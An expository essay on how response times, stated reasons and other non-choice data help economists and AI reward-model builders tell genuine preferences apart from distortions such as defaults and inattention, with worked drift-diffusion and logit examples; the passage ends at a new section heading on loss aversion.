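# Using response times, verbal reports and other non-choice data to identify distortions in choice

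## What choices leave undetermined, and what else can be recorded

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. Paul Samuelson developed this approach into the theory of revealed preference in the 1930s and 1940s. A person who takes an apple when a pear is also on offer reveals a preference for the apple, and anyone acting on that person's behalf should pick the apple too. The theory doesn't require access to feelings, but it does require choices to be consistent. Psychologists and behavioral economists have spent decades showing that they often aren't. People choose differently when someone reorders a list, changes a default or rewords a question. Several explanations for the inconsistency then tend to fit the choices equally well, and each implies different underlying preferences.

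Researchers can use non-choice data to tell such accounts apart. These data include anything recorded about a decision besides the option chosen, such as how long the person took, where they looked, what reasons they gave, how sure they felt and whether they understood the question. Economists and psychologists collect these data to find choice distortions, which are anything that makes a choice differ from what the person would choose with full understanding and no error. Researchers who train AI systems on human judgments face the same problem and have begun to collect these data too.

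### One choice, several explanations

An employer enrolls new staff in pension plan D unless they fill in a form to switch to plan E. A worker stays in D. She may have compared the plans and liked D better, or she may never have read the form. She may also have read it, leaned towards E and kept putting off the paperwork, which is inertia. The default is a frame, a feature of the presentation that can change the choice without changing the options. Revealed preference, applied literally, implies that D suits her, but that inference is sound only if she compared the plans.

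Some invented numbers show how little the choice settles. Suppose 80 workers in every 100 stay in D. Suppose also that a share *a* of all workers read the form, that a share *p* of the readers prefer D, and that everyone else stays put by default. The share who stay is then

(1 − *a*) + *a* × *p* = 0.8.

If everybody reads the form, 80 percent of workers prefer D. If only one in five reads it, none of the readers do. Every share between zero and 80 percent fits the data equally well, and surveying a million workers instead of a hundred would only measure the 80 percent more precisely. Economists call this a failure of identification. An explanation is identified when unlimited data of a given kind would single it out among the explanations under consideration.

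Changing the frame provides some of the missing information. Suppose the employer makes E the default for the next intake, and only 40 percent end up in D. This rules out the possibility that everyone simply compared the plans, since the figure would then have stayed at 80 percent. Under the inattention account, only readers can end up in D when E is the default, so *a* × *p* = 0.4. Together with the earlier equation, this gives *a* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.67, so six workers in ten read the form and two-thirds of readers prefer D. The equations do not determine what the non-readers would prefer.

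The inertia account needs a rule for how often people pick the option they value more. The most common is the logit model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values:

log [P(D) / P(E)] = *u*(D) − *u*(E).

Equal values give even odds, a difference of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of choosing the better option, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. If inertia adds a bonus *c* to whichever plan is the default, the log odds of choosing D equal the value difference plus *c* when D is the default and the value difference minus *c* when E is. These log odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so the value difference is 0.49 and the bonus is 0.90. With no default, 62 percent would choose D.

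So the two accounts reproduce both observed shares exactly but give different reasons why so many workers stay with the default. They also imply different remedies, a more noticeable form under the inattention account and a shorter form under the other. If the inattention account is correct, and non-readers have the same tastes as readers, about 13 of every 100 workers in the original intake are in a plan they would leave if they looked at it.

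Now let the employer's website log how long each worker spends on the enrollment page. The probability of a choice together with a time factors into two parts:

P(choice, time) = P(choice) × P(time | choice).

The accounts agree on the first factor, so only the second can separate them. But neither account implies anything about time without a linking assumption, which connects a recorded signal to a mental quantity. One candidate here is that reading the form takes at least a minute and that people who don't read it leave sooner. The table shows what follows from this assumption for the intake with D as the default.

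| Account, per 100 workers | Stay in D, under a minute | Stay in D, over a minute | Switch to E, over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention: non-readers leave quickly | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Inertia: everyone reads before deciding | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Inertia: half of those who stay see a long form and give up at once | 40 | 40 | 20 |

A spike of fast stayers would refute inertia if everyone reads before giving up, but not if some people abandon a long form on sight. Asking workers afterwards whether they knew they could switch might separate the top row from the bottom one, but this requires a further linking assumption, that they remember and answer honestly. Psychologists have worked out the link between time and value most fully in the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, determining both the choice and the response time.

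### What the logit model recovers, and its use in AI

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the logit model by adding to each option's value a random shock that the chooser sees and the observer doesn't. If the shocks follow an extreme value distribution with scale σ, the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values divided by σ. Choices reveal only this ratio, so a worker with strong preferences and large shocks can look the same as one with weak preferences and small shocks. Choices also don't reveal the level of the values, since adding ten to both options' values leaves the odds unchanged.

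Sequences of choices leave even more undetermined. Rawat and Rust describe a family of reward functions that all produce the same behavior. They differ only by an arbitrary bonus for each situation, which the person receives, suitably discounted, on entering and loses on leaving. The bonuses can't be inferred from her choices in that environment. But if the environment changes so that the same actions lead to different situations, the reward functions predict different behavior. An analyst whose model fits past data perfectly could therefore still be wrong about the effect of a pension reform.

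AI developers use the same rule to learn what people want from a machine. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the general scheme. A user's feedback trains a reward model, which then scores the behavior of an AI system that learns by trial and error. When the feedback consists of comparisons, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model assigns each answer a score, and the logit formula turns the difference in scores into a probability. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all comparisons. If annotators favor longer answers without reading them closely, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, much as plan D gained value from being the default. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume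 that machines can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from such data.

### Splitting behavior into goals and a way of pursuing them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing a person's behavior cannot separate her errors from her preferences, however many situations are observed. They describe her by a reward function *R*, which captures her goals, and a planner *p*, which turns goals into actions and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. Her policy, *p*(*R*), is the full list of what she would do in every situation. They then assume the observer knows the policy perfectly and ask what that implies about *R*.

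A policy alone implies nothing about the reward function behind it, because some planner connects any policy to any reward function. One such planner produces the policy regardless of the reward function it is given. The worker may want D, or E, or to be poor in old age, and in each case some form of irrationality would lead her to leave the pension form blank. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a would-be helper does, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes the helper's regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

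A preference for simple explanations does not rule out all of these contrived stories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function together. Running any planner on its reward function yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three contrived pairs are hardly any longer than the policy. The first has an empty reward function and a planner that ignores rewards. The second rewards exactly what the person does at each moment, and its planner maximizes that reward perfectly. The third reverses those rewards, and its planner does as badly as possible. A sensible account is longer because it has to store how far each bias pushes each decision, including why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine.

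Parts of this argument are less certain than the theorem. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and the claim that sensible accounts are complicated is a conjecture with qualitative support. A further result needs few assumptions. If we take any sensible account, reverse all the person's goals, and reverse the planner so that it aims at the opposite of whatever goals it receives, the behavior is identical and the program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person from someone with exactly opposite desires.

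Nobody believes that the pension worker hates everything she pursues, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this disbelief comes from something other than her behavior. People agree fairly well about when others are being irrational, so they must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which concern goals or planners and cannot be learned from observation alone. The logit model makes one such assumption, that people choose better options more often and err at random. This avoids the theorem's conclusion, but the model then treats every systematic error as a preference.

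The theorem also applies to non-choice data. A pause, a glance or a spoken reason is one more output of the person, and a sufficiently strange planner can produce it from any goals. Such data help only when combined with an assumption that ties the signal to one part of the account, for instance that a person who cannot say what the form was about did not weigh the plans. These assumptions are at least narrow, and researchers can check many of them in settings where they already know the right answer. The broad assumption that people are rational apart from noise is much harder to check.

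### The dispute over non-choice data in economics

Economists have argued about whether non-choice data belong in their field. Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Neuroeconomics*, argue that they do. William Jevons doubted in 1871 that anyone would ever measure feelings directly. Economists could infer feelings only from behavior, and wanted them only to predict behavior, so they adopted revealed preference and left feelings out. That was reasonable while no one could observe how the brain worked, but Camerer and colleagues hold that neuroscience has begun to change this. They think economists can at least use its findings to replace convenient assumptions with better ones. They also make the bolder claim that economists who had started from these findings would have built their theory on different foundations, with automatic and emotional processes alongside deliberation.

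The best-known reply is Gul and Pesendorfer's 2005 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They accept that psychology may inspire an economic model, but they reject using psychological or neural evidence to test one. In their view, the job of economics is to predict how choices respond to incentives and opportunities, so a model should include only variables relevant to what a person chooses, not those relevant only to how she chooses. Brain scans cannot refute such a model because it makes no claims about the brain.

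A commentary on Econlib (2006) accepts Gul and Pesendorfer's logic, since a discovery about cats cannot overturn a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that they come close to making economics a separate subject by definition. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, goes further, arguing that standard economics already relies on non-choice evidence because no choice procedure could reveal parts of its content.

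Gul and Pesendorfer have a good case if the only goal is prediction. If two models forecast the same choices under every tax and every default, a forecaster can use either. But someone acting on another person's behalf also needs to know which outcomes are good for that person. Bernheim (2016) gives an example in which people pick, from among the options whose score *u* clears some threshold, the one with the highest score *s*. One economist reads *u* as how good an option is and *s* as how much it stands out, so that people choose the most eye-catching option that is good enough. Another reads *u* as how much an option stands out and *s* as how good it is, so that people choose the best of the options they notice. Both economists predict the same choices, so choice data can't show which of them is right about what is good for people, which a pension regulator would want to know.

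Bernheim is not optimistic that other data would settle the question. If reported happiness tracked *u* and not *s*, that would support the economist who interprets *u* as value. But it would more likely track both, because attractive options tend to stand out. He thinks attempts to formally test competing theories with non-choice data have had limited success so far.

### Which choices count

Bernheim's own approach gives such data a smaller role. It grew out of *Beyond Revealed Preference*, in which Bernheim and Rangel keep choice as the measure of welfare but don't require choices to be consistent. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where her choices conflict, the criterion doesn't rank the options. In Bernheim's example, a person values an object at anything from $3 to $5, depending on the frame. The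 analyst concludes only that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her.

If a worker takes D when D is the default and E when E is the default, her choices don't establish a ranking of the two. The analyst can do better by excluding her unreliable choices. Those that remain make up the welfare-relevant domain. Non-choice data can provide grounds for excluding a choice, but they don't measure how well off she is, so the ranking still depends on her remaining choices. Bernheim also allows non-choice data a supporting role in predicting what people would choose in matters where they never get to choose, such as the risk of oil spills.

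Excluding mistakes requires a definition of a mistake, and the usual one is circular. Economists commonly define a mistake as a choice that conflicts with a person's true preferences, and then infer her true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Bernheim avoids this with two conditions that don't mention preferences. The person must have misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and there must be another available option that she would pick over the one she took in a setting free of the misunderstanding. In his example, Norma picks a yellow box because she remembers bananas inside, but it holds pears, and the red box holds apples. Her choice was a mistake if she would take the red box after looking in both, but not if she would still take the pears, even though she was confused about what the yellow box held.

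If Norma says on opening the box that she would have been happier with apples, her regret is not enough to show a misunderstanding, because she may only have changed her mind. She identifies the misunderstanding if she says that she had forgotten about the pears.

Bernheim uses this definition to criticize a well-known study by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft, which found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when the cashier adds it. They treated purchases made when the tags left out the tax as distorted, but Bernheim objects that they asserted this mistake without proving it. Their own survey of shoppers leaving the store showed that people knew about the tax. Shoppers may have failed to think of it in the aisle, which would be a misunderstanding in Bernheim's sense. Or a tag that mentions tax may make people dwell on handing money to the government, and then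 neither frame is faulty.

Bernheim illustrates the method with a hypothetical man who understands little about finance and saves nothing when left alone. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships get him to save 10 percent, though they teach him nothing. After an adviser explains the consequences of each option without recommending any, the man chooses 8 percent, and he would choose 10 percent over zero if those were his only options. The analyst counts only the choices he makes after hearing the explanation. Those choices justify the advertisements if advising everyone costs too much, and the analyst never has to decide how much people ought to save.

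Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, attack the wider practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as errors that hide a set of true preferences. Bernheim shares much of their suspicion. He doubts that people have a complete ranking of their options and thinks they weigh things up afresh each time they choose. His framework doesn't require such a ranking, because it can leave a conflict between two well-informed choices unresolved. But it does require a setting that removes the misunderstanding without influencing the choice in some other way, and a perfectly neutral adviser would be hard to find.

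### The kinds of non-choice data

Non-choice data differ a good deal in price and in how much they disturb the decision.

| Data | Cost | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision times | Almost nothing; any computer can log them | None that the person notices |
| Eye movements | Trackers from about $100, against many thousands fifteen years earlier | Low; a small camera below the screen |
| Information search by mouse | Software only | Moderate; hiding information behind boxes can change how people search |
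| Stated reasons | Cheap to collect, laborious to code | Moderate; people must put a decision into words |
| Comprehension checks and confidence ratings | A few extra questions | Low to moderate; a question can prompt second thoughts |
| Heart rate, sweating, pupil size | Modest equipment | Low to moderate; some sensors touch the skin |
| Brain activity | High for scanners, lower for scalp electrodes | High in a scanner |

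The expensive methods are not the easiest to interpret. Camerer and colleagues reported that, as of 2005, a typical brain scanner could resolve activity to three millimeters and several seconds, while the processes of interest occur on scales of about a tenth of a millimeter and a tenth of a second. Scalp electrodes are fast enough but reach only the outer brain. Measures of bodily signals are quick and portable, but very different situations, such as a traffic stop and a blind date, can produce similar readings.

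Surveys cost little to run, but people distort their answers somewhat. In pilot surveys that Bernheim ran with James Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, although many rated their past happiness that low.

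## How decision times reveal the strength of a preference

A single choice shows which option a person favoured but not how strongly. A worker who chooses pension plan D over plan E may strongly prefer D or barely care. The time she takes can help distinguish the two, because people tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better for them and slowly when the options are close. Most attempts to infer strength of preference from decision times begin with the drift-diffusion model. Psychologists use it for tasks with a correct answer, such as judging whether more of the dots on a screen are moving left or right. Economists now apply it to choices between snacks, gambles and payments at different dates.

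### The drift-diffusion model step by step

Suppose that as the worker compares the plans, she keeps a running total of the evidence. It starts at zero, rises when something favors D and falls when something favors E. In each short interval, the total changes by the drift *v* times the length of the interval, plus random noise that averages zero. If D is better for her, *v* is positive and the total tends to climb, though noise can push it down for a while. She takes D if the total reaches +*b* first and E if it reaches −*b* first. Economists usually interpret the drift as the difference in value between the options, and the boundary *b* as caution, since a person with a larger *b* waits for more evidence.

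For constant boundaries and noise of one unit, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, give the chance of choosing the better option and the mean decision time:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*bv*))

mean time = (*b* / *v*) × tanh(*bv*)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as *bv* grows. If an analyst records +1 for each choice of the better option and −1 for each choice of the worse one, the mean choice is tanh(*bv*), and so

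mean choice / mean time = *v* / *b*.

Because the noise averages out, the total at the moment of decision equals, on average, *v* times the mean time. That total is always +*b* or −*b*, so its average is also *b* times the mean choice. Equating the two shows that the mean choice divided by the mean time is *v*/*b*. Echenique and colleagues show that this ratio still holds if the total starts from a different random point on each occasion, so long as those points average zero. It fails under starting-point bias, when the person leans towards one response before she looks at the options.

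Two workers, Ines and Karl, both do better with D. Ines has a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 1, while Karl has a drift of 0.25 and a boundary of 2. The table compares these combinations of drift and boundary with some others.

| | Drift *v* | Boundary *b* | Chooses D | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, hasty | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ines | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
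| Keen, hasty | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 | 2 |
| Indifferent, cautious | 0 | 2 | 50% | 4.00 | 0 |
| Karl | 0.25 | 2 | 73% | 3.70 | 0.125 |
| Keen, cautious | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 0.5 |

Ines and Karl choose D equally often, because choices depend only on the product *bv*, which is 0.5 for both. The log odds of choosing D are 2*bv*, so the value difference in a logit model mixes strength of preference with caution. Decision times make it possible to separate the two, because multiplying the product by the ratio *v*/*b* gives *v*², and dividing the product by the ratio gives *b*². For Ines, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so her drift is 0.5. For Karl, 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625, so his drift is 0.25. Like the choices, the ratio is not enough on its own, because Ines has the same ratio as the keen, cautious worker in the last row.

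This calculation assumes that the noise is the same for everybody and that the recorded time includes only deliberation. Multiplying the drift, the boundary and the noise by the same number changes neither choices nor times, so Karl's drift might look low only because his evidence is noisier. Comparing two people therefore depends more on the first assumption than comparing two decisions by the same person does. The second assumption fails if, for example, reading and clicking add one unit to every decision. An analyst who ignores this will estimate Ines's drift at 0.35 and Karl's at 0.22, which shrinks the difference between them by about half.

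### Evidence that close decisions take longer

Many things besides strength of preference affect decision times, including age, habit and the complexity of the question. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested whether the effect of preference is large enough to detect despite these other influences. They used four sets of data on gambles, delayed payments and the division of money with a stranger. From each person's choices they estimated a single number, such as how much more heavily the person weighs a loss than an equal gain. For each question they calculated the value of that number at which someone would be indifferent between the options. In every set of data, decisions were slowest when the person's number equaled the indifference value, and faster the further apart the two were.

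In an experiment by Konovalov and Krajbich, all 61 participants first chose between nothing and an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who weighs each dollar lost as heavily as $1.60 gained is indifferent, because 7.5 × 1.6 = 12. Forty-four people refused the gamble, which on a standard reading implies only that each of them weighs losses more than 1.6 times as heavily as gains. Those who took longer to refuse tended to have loss weights closer to 1.6, as estimated from all 30 choices each person made, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was about the same, at 0.41, but with so few people it could be due to chance.

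Response times carry some of this information even without a record of the choices. A quick answer to one question about a delayed payment could come from a very patient person or a very impatient one. But if the delayed payment gets larger, a patient person decides faster and an impatient one slower. Konovalov and Krajbich used a simple version of this idea. They took the slowest tenth of each person's decisions, calculated the value that would have made her indifferent in each, and averaged those values. They used slow decisions because fast ones occur at any strength of preference, while very slow ones occur almost only near indifference. The correlations between their estimates and the choice-based ones ranged from 0.44 to 0.71. Fitting a full drift-diffusion model to the times alone, with the same boundary for everyone, gave lower correlations, from 0.36 to 0.57.

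Slow choices were also less stable. When people faced the same gamble twice, their first choice took a median of 2.36 seconds if they later reversed it and 1.4 seconds if they repeated it. For delayed payments, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. An analyst looking for unreliable choices to exclude might therefore start with the slow ones. But the model also implies that a wrong choice near indifference makes the person only slightly worse off, so the choices easiest to flag this way may matter least.

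These decisions took one to three seconds on average, much less time than most people spend choosing a pension. John Clithero's 2018 study of snack choices, also a quick task, used a drift-diffusion model to predict choices outside the data used to estimate it. Konovalov and Krajbich credit the study with improving such predictions. The predicted choice frequencies still differed from the observed ones by about 21 percentage points on average.

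### Estimating tastes from choices and times together

Echenique and colleagues turn the ratio of mean choice to mean time into a general estimator. Let *z* be +1 or −1 depending on which option the person took, let *t* be her decision time, and let *g* be a guess at *v*/*b* for that pair of options. They choose the guesses that minimize the average of

*t* × *g*² / 2 − *z* × *g*.

If the person faces one pair many times, the minimum is at the mean of *z* divided by the mean of *t*, which is exactly *v*/*b*. When the person repeatedly chooses the same option, the estimate is therefore larger if the choices are quick than if they are slow. The method connects different pairs by treating the drift as a weighted sum of the differences between the options, for instance in money and delay. The problem is then quadratic in the weights, so it is easy to solve.

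This approach requires a formula only for the ratio, not for the whole distribution of decision times. It is therefore practical when starting points vary at random, which makes the usual maximum-likelihood estimate hard to compute. With weights *w* and boundary *b*, the estimator recovers *w*/*b* and an ordinary logit model of the same choices recovers *b* × *w*, so together they give both the weights and the boundary. In the basic model with a linear drift, the expected squared error in the estimated drift relative to the boundary shrinks in proportion to one over the number of decisions.

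Echenique and colleagues tested the method on an existing experiment in which 100 people chose between some amount of money now and $10 later. For each person, they fitted each model to 100 choices and used it to predict roughly 40 others. The model that used decision times got 6.27 percent of the predictions wrong, compared with 7.54 percent for the model that used only choices, a difference of about half a choice per person. A race model, in which each option accumulates its own total of evidence and the first to reach a threshold is chosen, got 12.15 percent wrong.

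Including response times in the model also made most participants appear more patient. The weights on money and delay together imply a discount factor, which is the share of its value that a payment keeps for each extra unit of delay. This factor was larger for almost 90 percent of participants when the model used times, so choices alone seem to have understated patience slightly. The better predictions are a reason to trust the new estimates, although the improvement was small.

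The model fit the response times less convincingly than Echenique and colleagues suggest. They present it as a success that about 95 percent of observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. But in a drift-diffusion model with constant boundaries, only about 83 percent of an indifferent person's times should fall within that range. The observed times apparently varied less than the model predicts, perhaps because people spent part of each recorded time reading and clicking.

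### A test that works for any shape of noise

The logit and drift-diffusion models both assume noise of a particular kind. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2021, show how much can depend on this. In their example, a person chooses between $1 for sure and a one-in-twenty chance of $20. Her attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, and she takes the sure dollar 60 percent of the time. A logit model would conclude that she prefers it. But when she does want the gamble she can want it a great deal, and its average utility across all occasions is slightly higher. Without some assumption about the noise, choice frequencies reveal nothing about which option has the higher average utility. (One could object that average utility is the wrong measure for someone who wants the dollar most of the time, but it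 is what random-utility models set out to recover.)

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace the assumption about noise with one about time. On each occasion the person has a momentary preference for *x* or for *y*, and she chooses accordingly. The stronger that momentary preference is, the faster she decides. The relation between strength and speed can have almost any shape, provided it always slopes this way and is the same for both options. Let *p* be the share of choices that go to *x*, and let *F*ₓ(*t*) and *F*ᵧ(*t*) be the shares of *x* choices and *y* choices that she has made by time *t*. The theorem is that her average utility for *x* is at least as high as for *y* if

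*p* × *F*ₓ(*t*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × *F*ᵧ(*t*) at every time *t*.

This condition means that at every moment, at least as many choices of *x* as of *y* have already been made. The choices made by a given time are those in which the momentary preference exceeded a certain strength. The condition therefore implies that, at every level of strength, preferences for *x* beyond that level are at least as common as those for *y*. Summing over all levels shows that the average preference can't favor *y*.

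A majority of choices can fail this test. In an invented example, Lena and Omar each choose ten times between two snacks, and each picks *x* six times.

| Seconds elapsed | Lena: *x* so far | Lena: *y* so far | Omar: *x* so far | Omar: *y* so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

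Lena's choices reveal a preference for *x*, because *x* leads at every moment. Omar chose *x* six times and *y* four times, but his choices don't reveal a preference for *x*, because all his choices of *y* came in the first two seconds and put *y* ahead early on. Suppose the strength of his preference on each occasion is 6 divided by the time in seconds. The strengths then add up to 18 for *y* and only 9.2 for *x*, so on average he prefers *y*. If the strength is instead 20 minus the time, the totals are 74 for *y* and 95 for *x*, so on average he prefers *x*. Stronger preferences produce faster choices under both rules, and Omar's data cannot show which is right. His choices don't reveal a preference for *y* either, because *y* would have to lead at every moment, including the last. The test can therefore confirm that someone prefers the option they chose more often, or leave the question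 open, but it cannot show that they prefer the other option.

An analyst who trusts the logit model loses little by using the test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that data from any model with symmetric noise will pass, as long as stronger preferences produce faster choices. Data from drift-diffusion models whose boundaries stay constant or narrow over time will also pass. These results hold for unlimited data, but in a sample of ten choices, one fast, atypical choice can make the data fail. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that slightly more than 60 percent of the choices in Clithero's snack data passed.

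The theorem helps most in testing whether an odd pattern of choices is just noise. Some people choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, which could be random error or a real feature of their preferences. Benkert and colleagues cite later work in which a sizable fraction of such choices pass the test, so consistent preferences plus noise can't explain them. But choices that pass can still be systematically distorted. If a default makes plan D more attractive on every occasion, it raises D's average attractiveness, and the data will reveal a preference for D.

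### Predicting choices that nobody has observed

Response times can also rank two options that a person has never compared. Suppose she usually picks lottery A over a reference lottery and usually picks lottery B over it too. If she picks A much faster, A is probably further above the reference, and she should prefer it to B. But "faster" is hard to define when both choices and times vary. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, use a measure that follows from the same theory if the noise is symmetric. For each lottery that beats the reference, they find the time by which the person has chosen that lottery in half of all her decisions between the two, and they rank lotteries with shorter times higher. With symmetric noise, half of all momentary preferences are stronger than the average one, so this is how long she takes when her preference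 is exactly average. If she picks a lottery 80 percent of the time, this time is when 62.5 percent of those choices have been made, since 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested the time-based method on two existing experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries. One had 60 participants who made 960 choices each, and the other had 30 who made 200 each. The method correctly predicted 76 percent of the held-out choices in the larger experiment and 72 percent in the smaller. The best of four standard methods, each with a fixed formula for utility and noise, correctly predicted 60 and 59 percent. The time-based method had earlier predicted snack choices with 81 percent accuracy.

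These gains are large, but the standard methods predicted poorly, some barely better than a coin toss. Unlike the new method, they also ignore response times and impose a formula for utility, and the comparison can't show which of these differences reduced their accuracy more. The new method lost its advantage when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted how often people would choose each lottery rather than just which one they would prefer. Predicting how often also requires assuming that the noise has the same shape for every pair. In the larger experiment, the time-based predictions were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for the best standard method. In the smaller one, the errors were 26 and 19 points, and a different standard method was best.

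The approach also requires each person to repeat the same choices many times, among options that share a reference. Researchers can easily arrange this in a laboratory, but people rarely repeat decisions such as enrolling in a pension.

### Surveys and defaults

In a survey, the answers of many people can replace one person's repeated choices. The theorem then concerns the group's average strength of feeling. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, use response times from large representative surveys to reveal what groups prefer, rank how strongly different populations prefer it, and measure bias in the responses. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, compare how happy two groups are. One group is happier if, at every moment, a larger share of its members have already said they are happy and a smaller share that they are unhappy. Standard survey models often simply assume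 a pattern like this. Liu and Netzer found support for the usual assumptions on some common questions but not on others.

Benkert and colleagues used the same survey data to ask whether extra income adds less happiness the more a person has. Among 3,743 respondents, the share who called themselves "rather happy" rose with income at a decreasing rate. This pattern alone proves little, because it could come from how people turn feelings into answers. With response times included, the data were consistent with extra income bringing smaller gains in average happiness at higher incomes, and clearly rejected larger gains. Because some people are generally faster than others, the researchers measured each response time relative to the time the same person took to answer a simple question about marital status.

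To correct for the systematic distortion that defaults cause, they assume that opposite defaults push a truly indifferent person equally hard in opposite directions. In the pension example, she would take as long to accept D when D is the default as to accept E when E is the default. People who truly prefer an option accept it faster than she does when it is the default. At her decision time, therefore, the share of the first intake who have accepted D and the share of the second who have accepted E should add up to 100 percent. In the end, 80 percent stay in D when it is the default and 60 percent stay in E when E is the default. If 55 percent have accepted D and 45 percent have accepted E after 90 seconds, then 55 percent truly prefer D.

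Benkert and colleagues checked this method against an experiment on COVID-19 vaccination with about 600 participants. Some read that they already had an appointment, some that they had none, and some faced a neutral question with no default. The share choosing to stay unvaccinated was 30.3 percent with an appointment and 34.2 percent without one. The method's prediction from these two groups was 33.8 percent for the neutral question, and the actual share was 33.5 percent. Averaging the two groups would have given 32.3 percent. Some of this accuracy must be luck, because with about 200 people in each group, the sampling error in each share is around three percentage points, nearly as large as the whole effect of the default. When Benkert and colleagues resampled the data 5,000 times, the time-based prediction was the closest of three methods in 55 percent of the samples.

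Inattention is a more serious problem. On the earlier inattention account, 40 in every 100 workers never read the pension form, and two-thirds of the readers prefer D. If the non-readers accept any default within a minute, the method classifies them as having a strong preference for D in the intake where D is the default, and for E in the other. If the readers' acceptances of the two defaults also build up at the same pace, the method gives an estimate that 53 percent prefer D, compared with 67 percent among workers who compared the plans.

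### How secure is the link between strength and speed?

All of these methods assume that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Extensive laboratory evidence supports this, and Benkert and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the laboratory. Journal editors take longer to decide on papers close to the line between acceptance and rejection, and the time eBay sellers take to answer an offer depends systematically on its value to them. In Liu and Netzer's online survey, people who answered faster approved more strongly of the answer they gave.

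A further check uses the idea that slow deciders are close to indifference, so their answers should change more easily. Benkert and colleagues took data from 1,200 people who had judged whether it is acceptable to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. About 43 percent said yes, compared with 84 percent when the question was about pulling a lever to divert the trolley towards one person. The researchers compared pairs of groups, such as women and men or young and old people, and predicted which group's answers would differ more between the two questions, using only answers and response times from the first. They could make a prediction for eight of nine pairs, and all eight were correct.

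Choices and response times for a single pair of options can never refute the assumption, because some distribution of momentary preferences reproduces any such data exactly. Testing it requires several pairs, or a separate measure of preference strength such as the choice-based estimates that Konovalov and Krajbich used.

The theorem also assumes that speed depends on strength in the same way for both options, which is doubtful when one option is a default that takes a single click. Benkert and colleagues relax this assumption by adjusting the times for one option before comparing them. In the invented data, suppose choosing *y* takes an extra second of clicking. Subtracting a second from each of Lena's *y* times still leads to the conclusion that she prefers *x*. Subtracting two seconds does not, because *y* is then ahead at the shortest times. An analyst who doesn't know the right adjustment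 can try a range of them and trust only the conclusions that hold for every one.

Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, provide a stricter test of the drift-diffusion model itself, including versions in which the boundary moves over time. A test is necessary because averages can't refute the model. Almost any choice frequency and mean time will match some drift and some boundary, as they did for Ines and Karl. Fudenberg and colleagues instead use the share *p*(*t*) who choose *x* among decisions made at exactly time *t*. They define the imbalance of choices at that time as

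*I*(*t*) = (2*p*(*t*) − 1) × log[*p*(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*))],

which is zero when choices are evenly split and grows as they become one-sided. If the model is correct, the drift must equal the square root of the average imbalance divided by twice the mean time. The boundary at time *t* must equal the log odds of choosing *x* at that time divided by twice the drift. For Ines, the imbalance is 0.46 and the mean time 0.92, which gives back her drift of 0.5 and her boundary of 1.

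This leaves no free parameters, so the model implies a complete distribution of decision times to compare with the observed one. If Ines always took exactly 0.92 units, her averages would fit perfectly, but the test would reject the model. The boundary must also be the same for every pair of options, and the drift between *x* and *z* must equal the drift between *x* and *y* plus the drift between *y* and *z*. The second condition is especially relevant to preferences, because it has to hold if drift is a difference between two values. Fudenberg and colleagues work out a statistical version of the test for a single pair but don't apply it to data in that paper.

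Even a model that met all these conditions could mislead an analyst about what is good for a person. A worker who misreads the fees on plan E may gather evidence for plan D quickly and consistently, and her high drift will look like a strong preference for D.

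## Loss aversion: overweighted losses or a readiness to refuse

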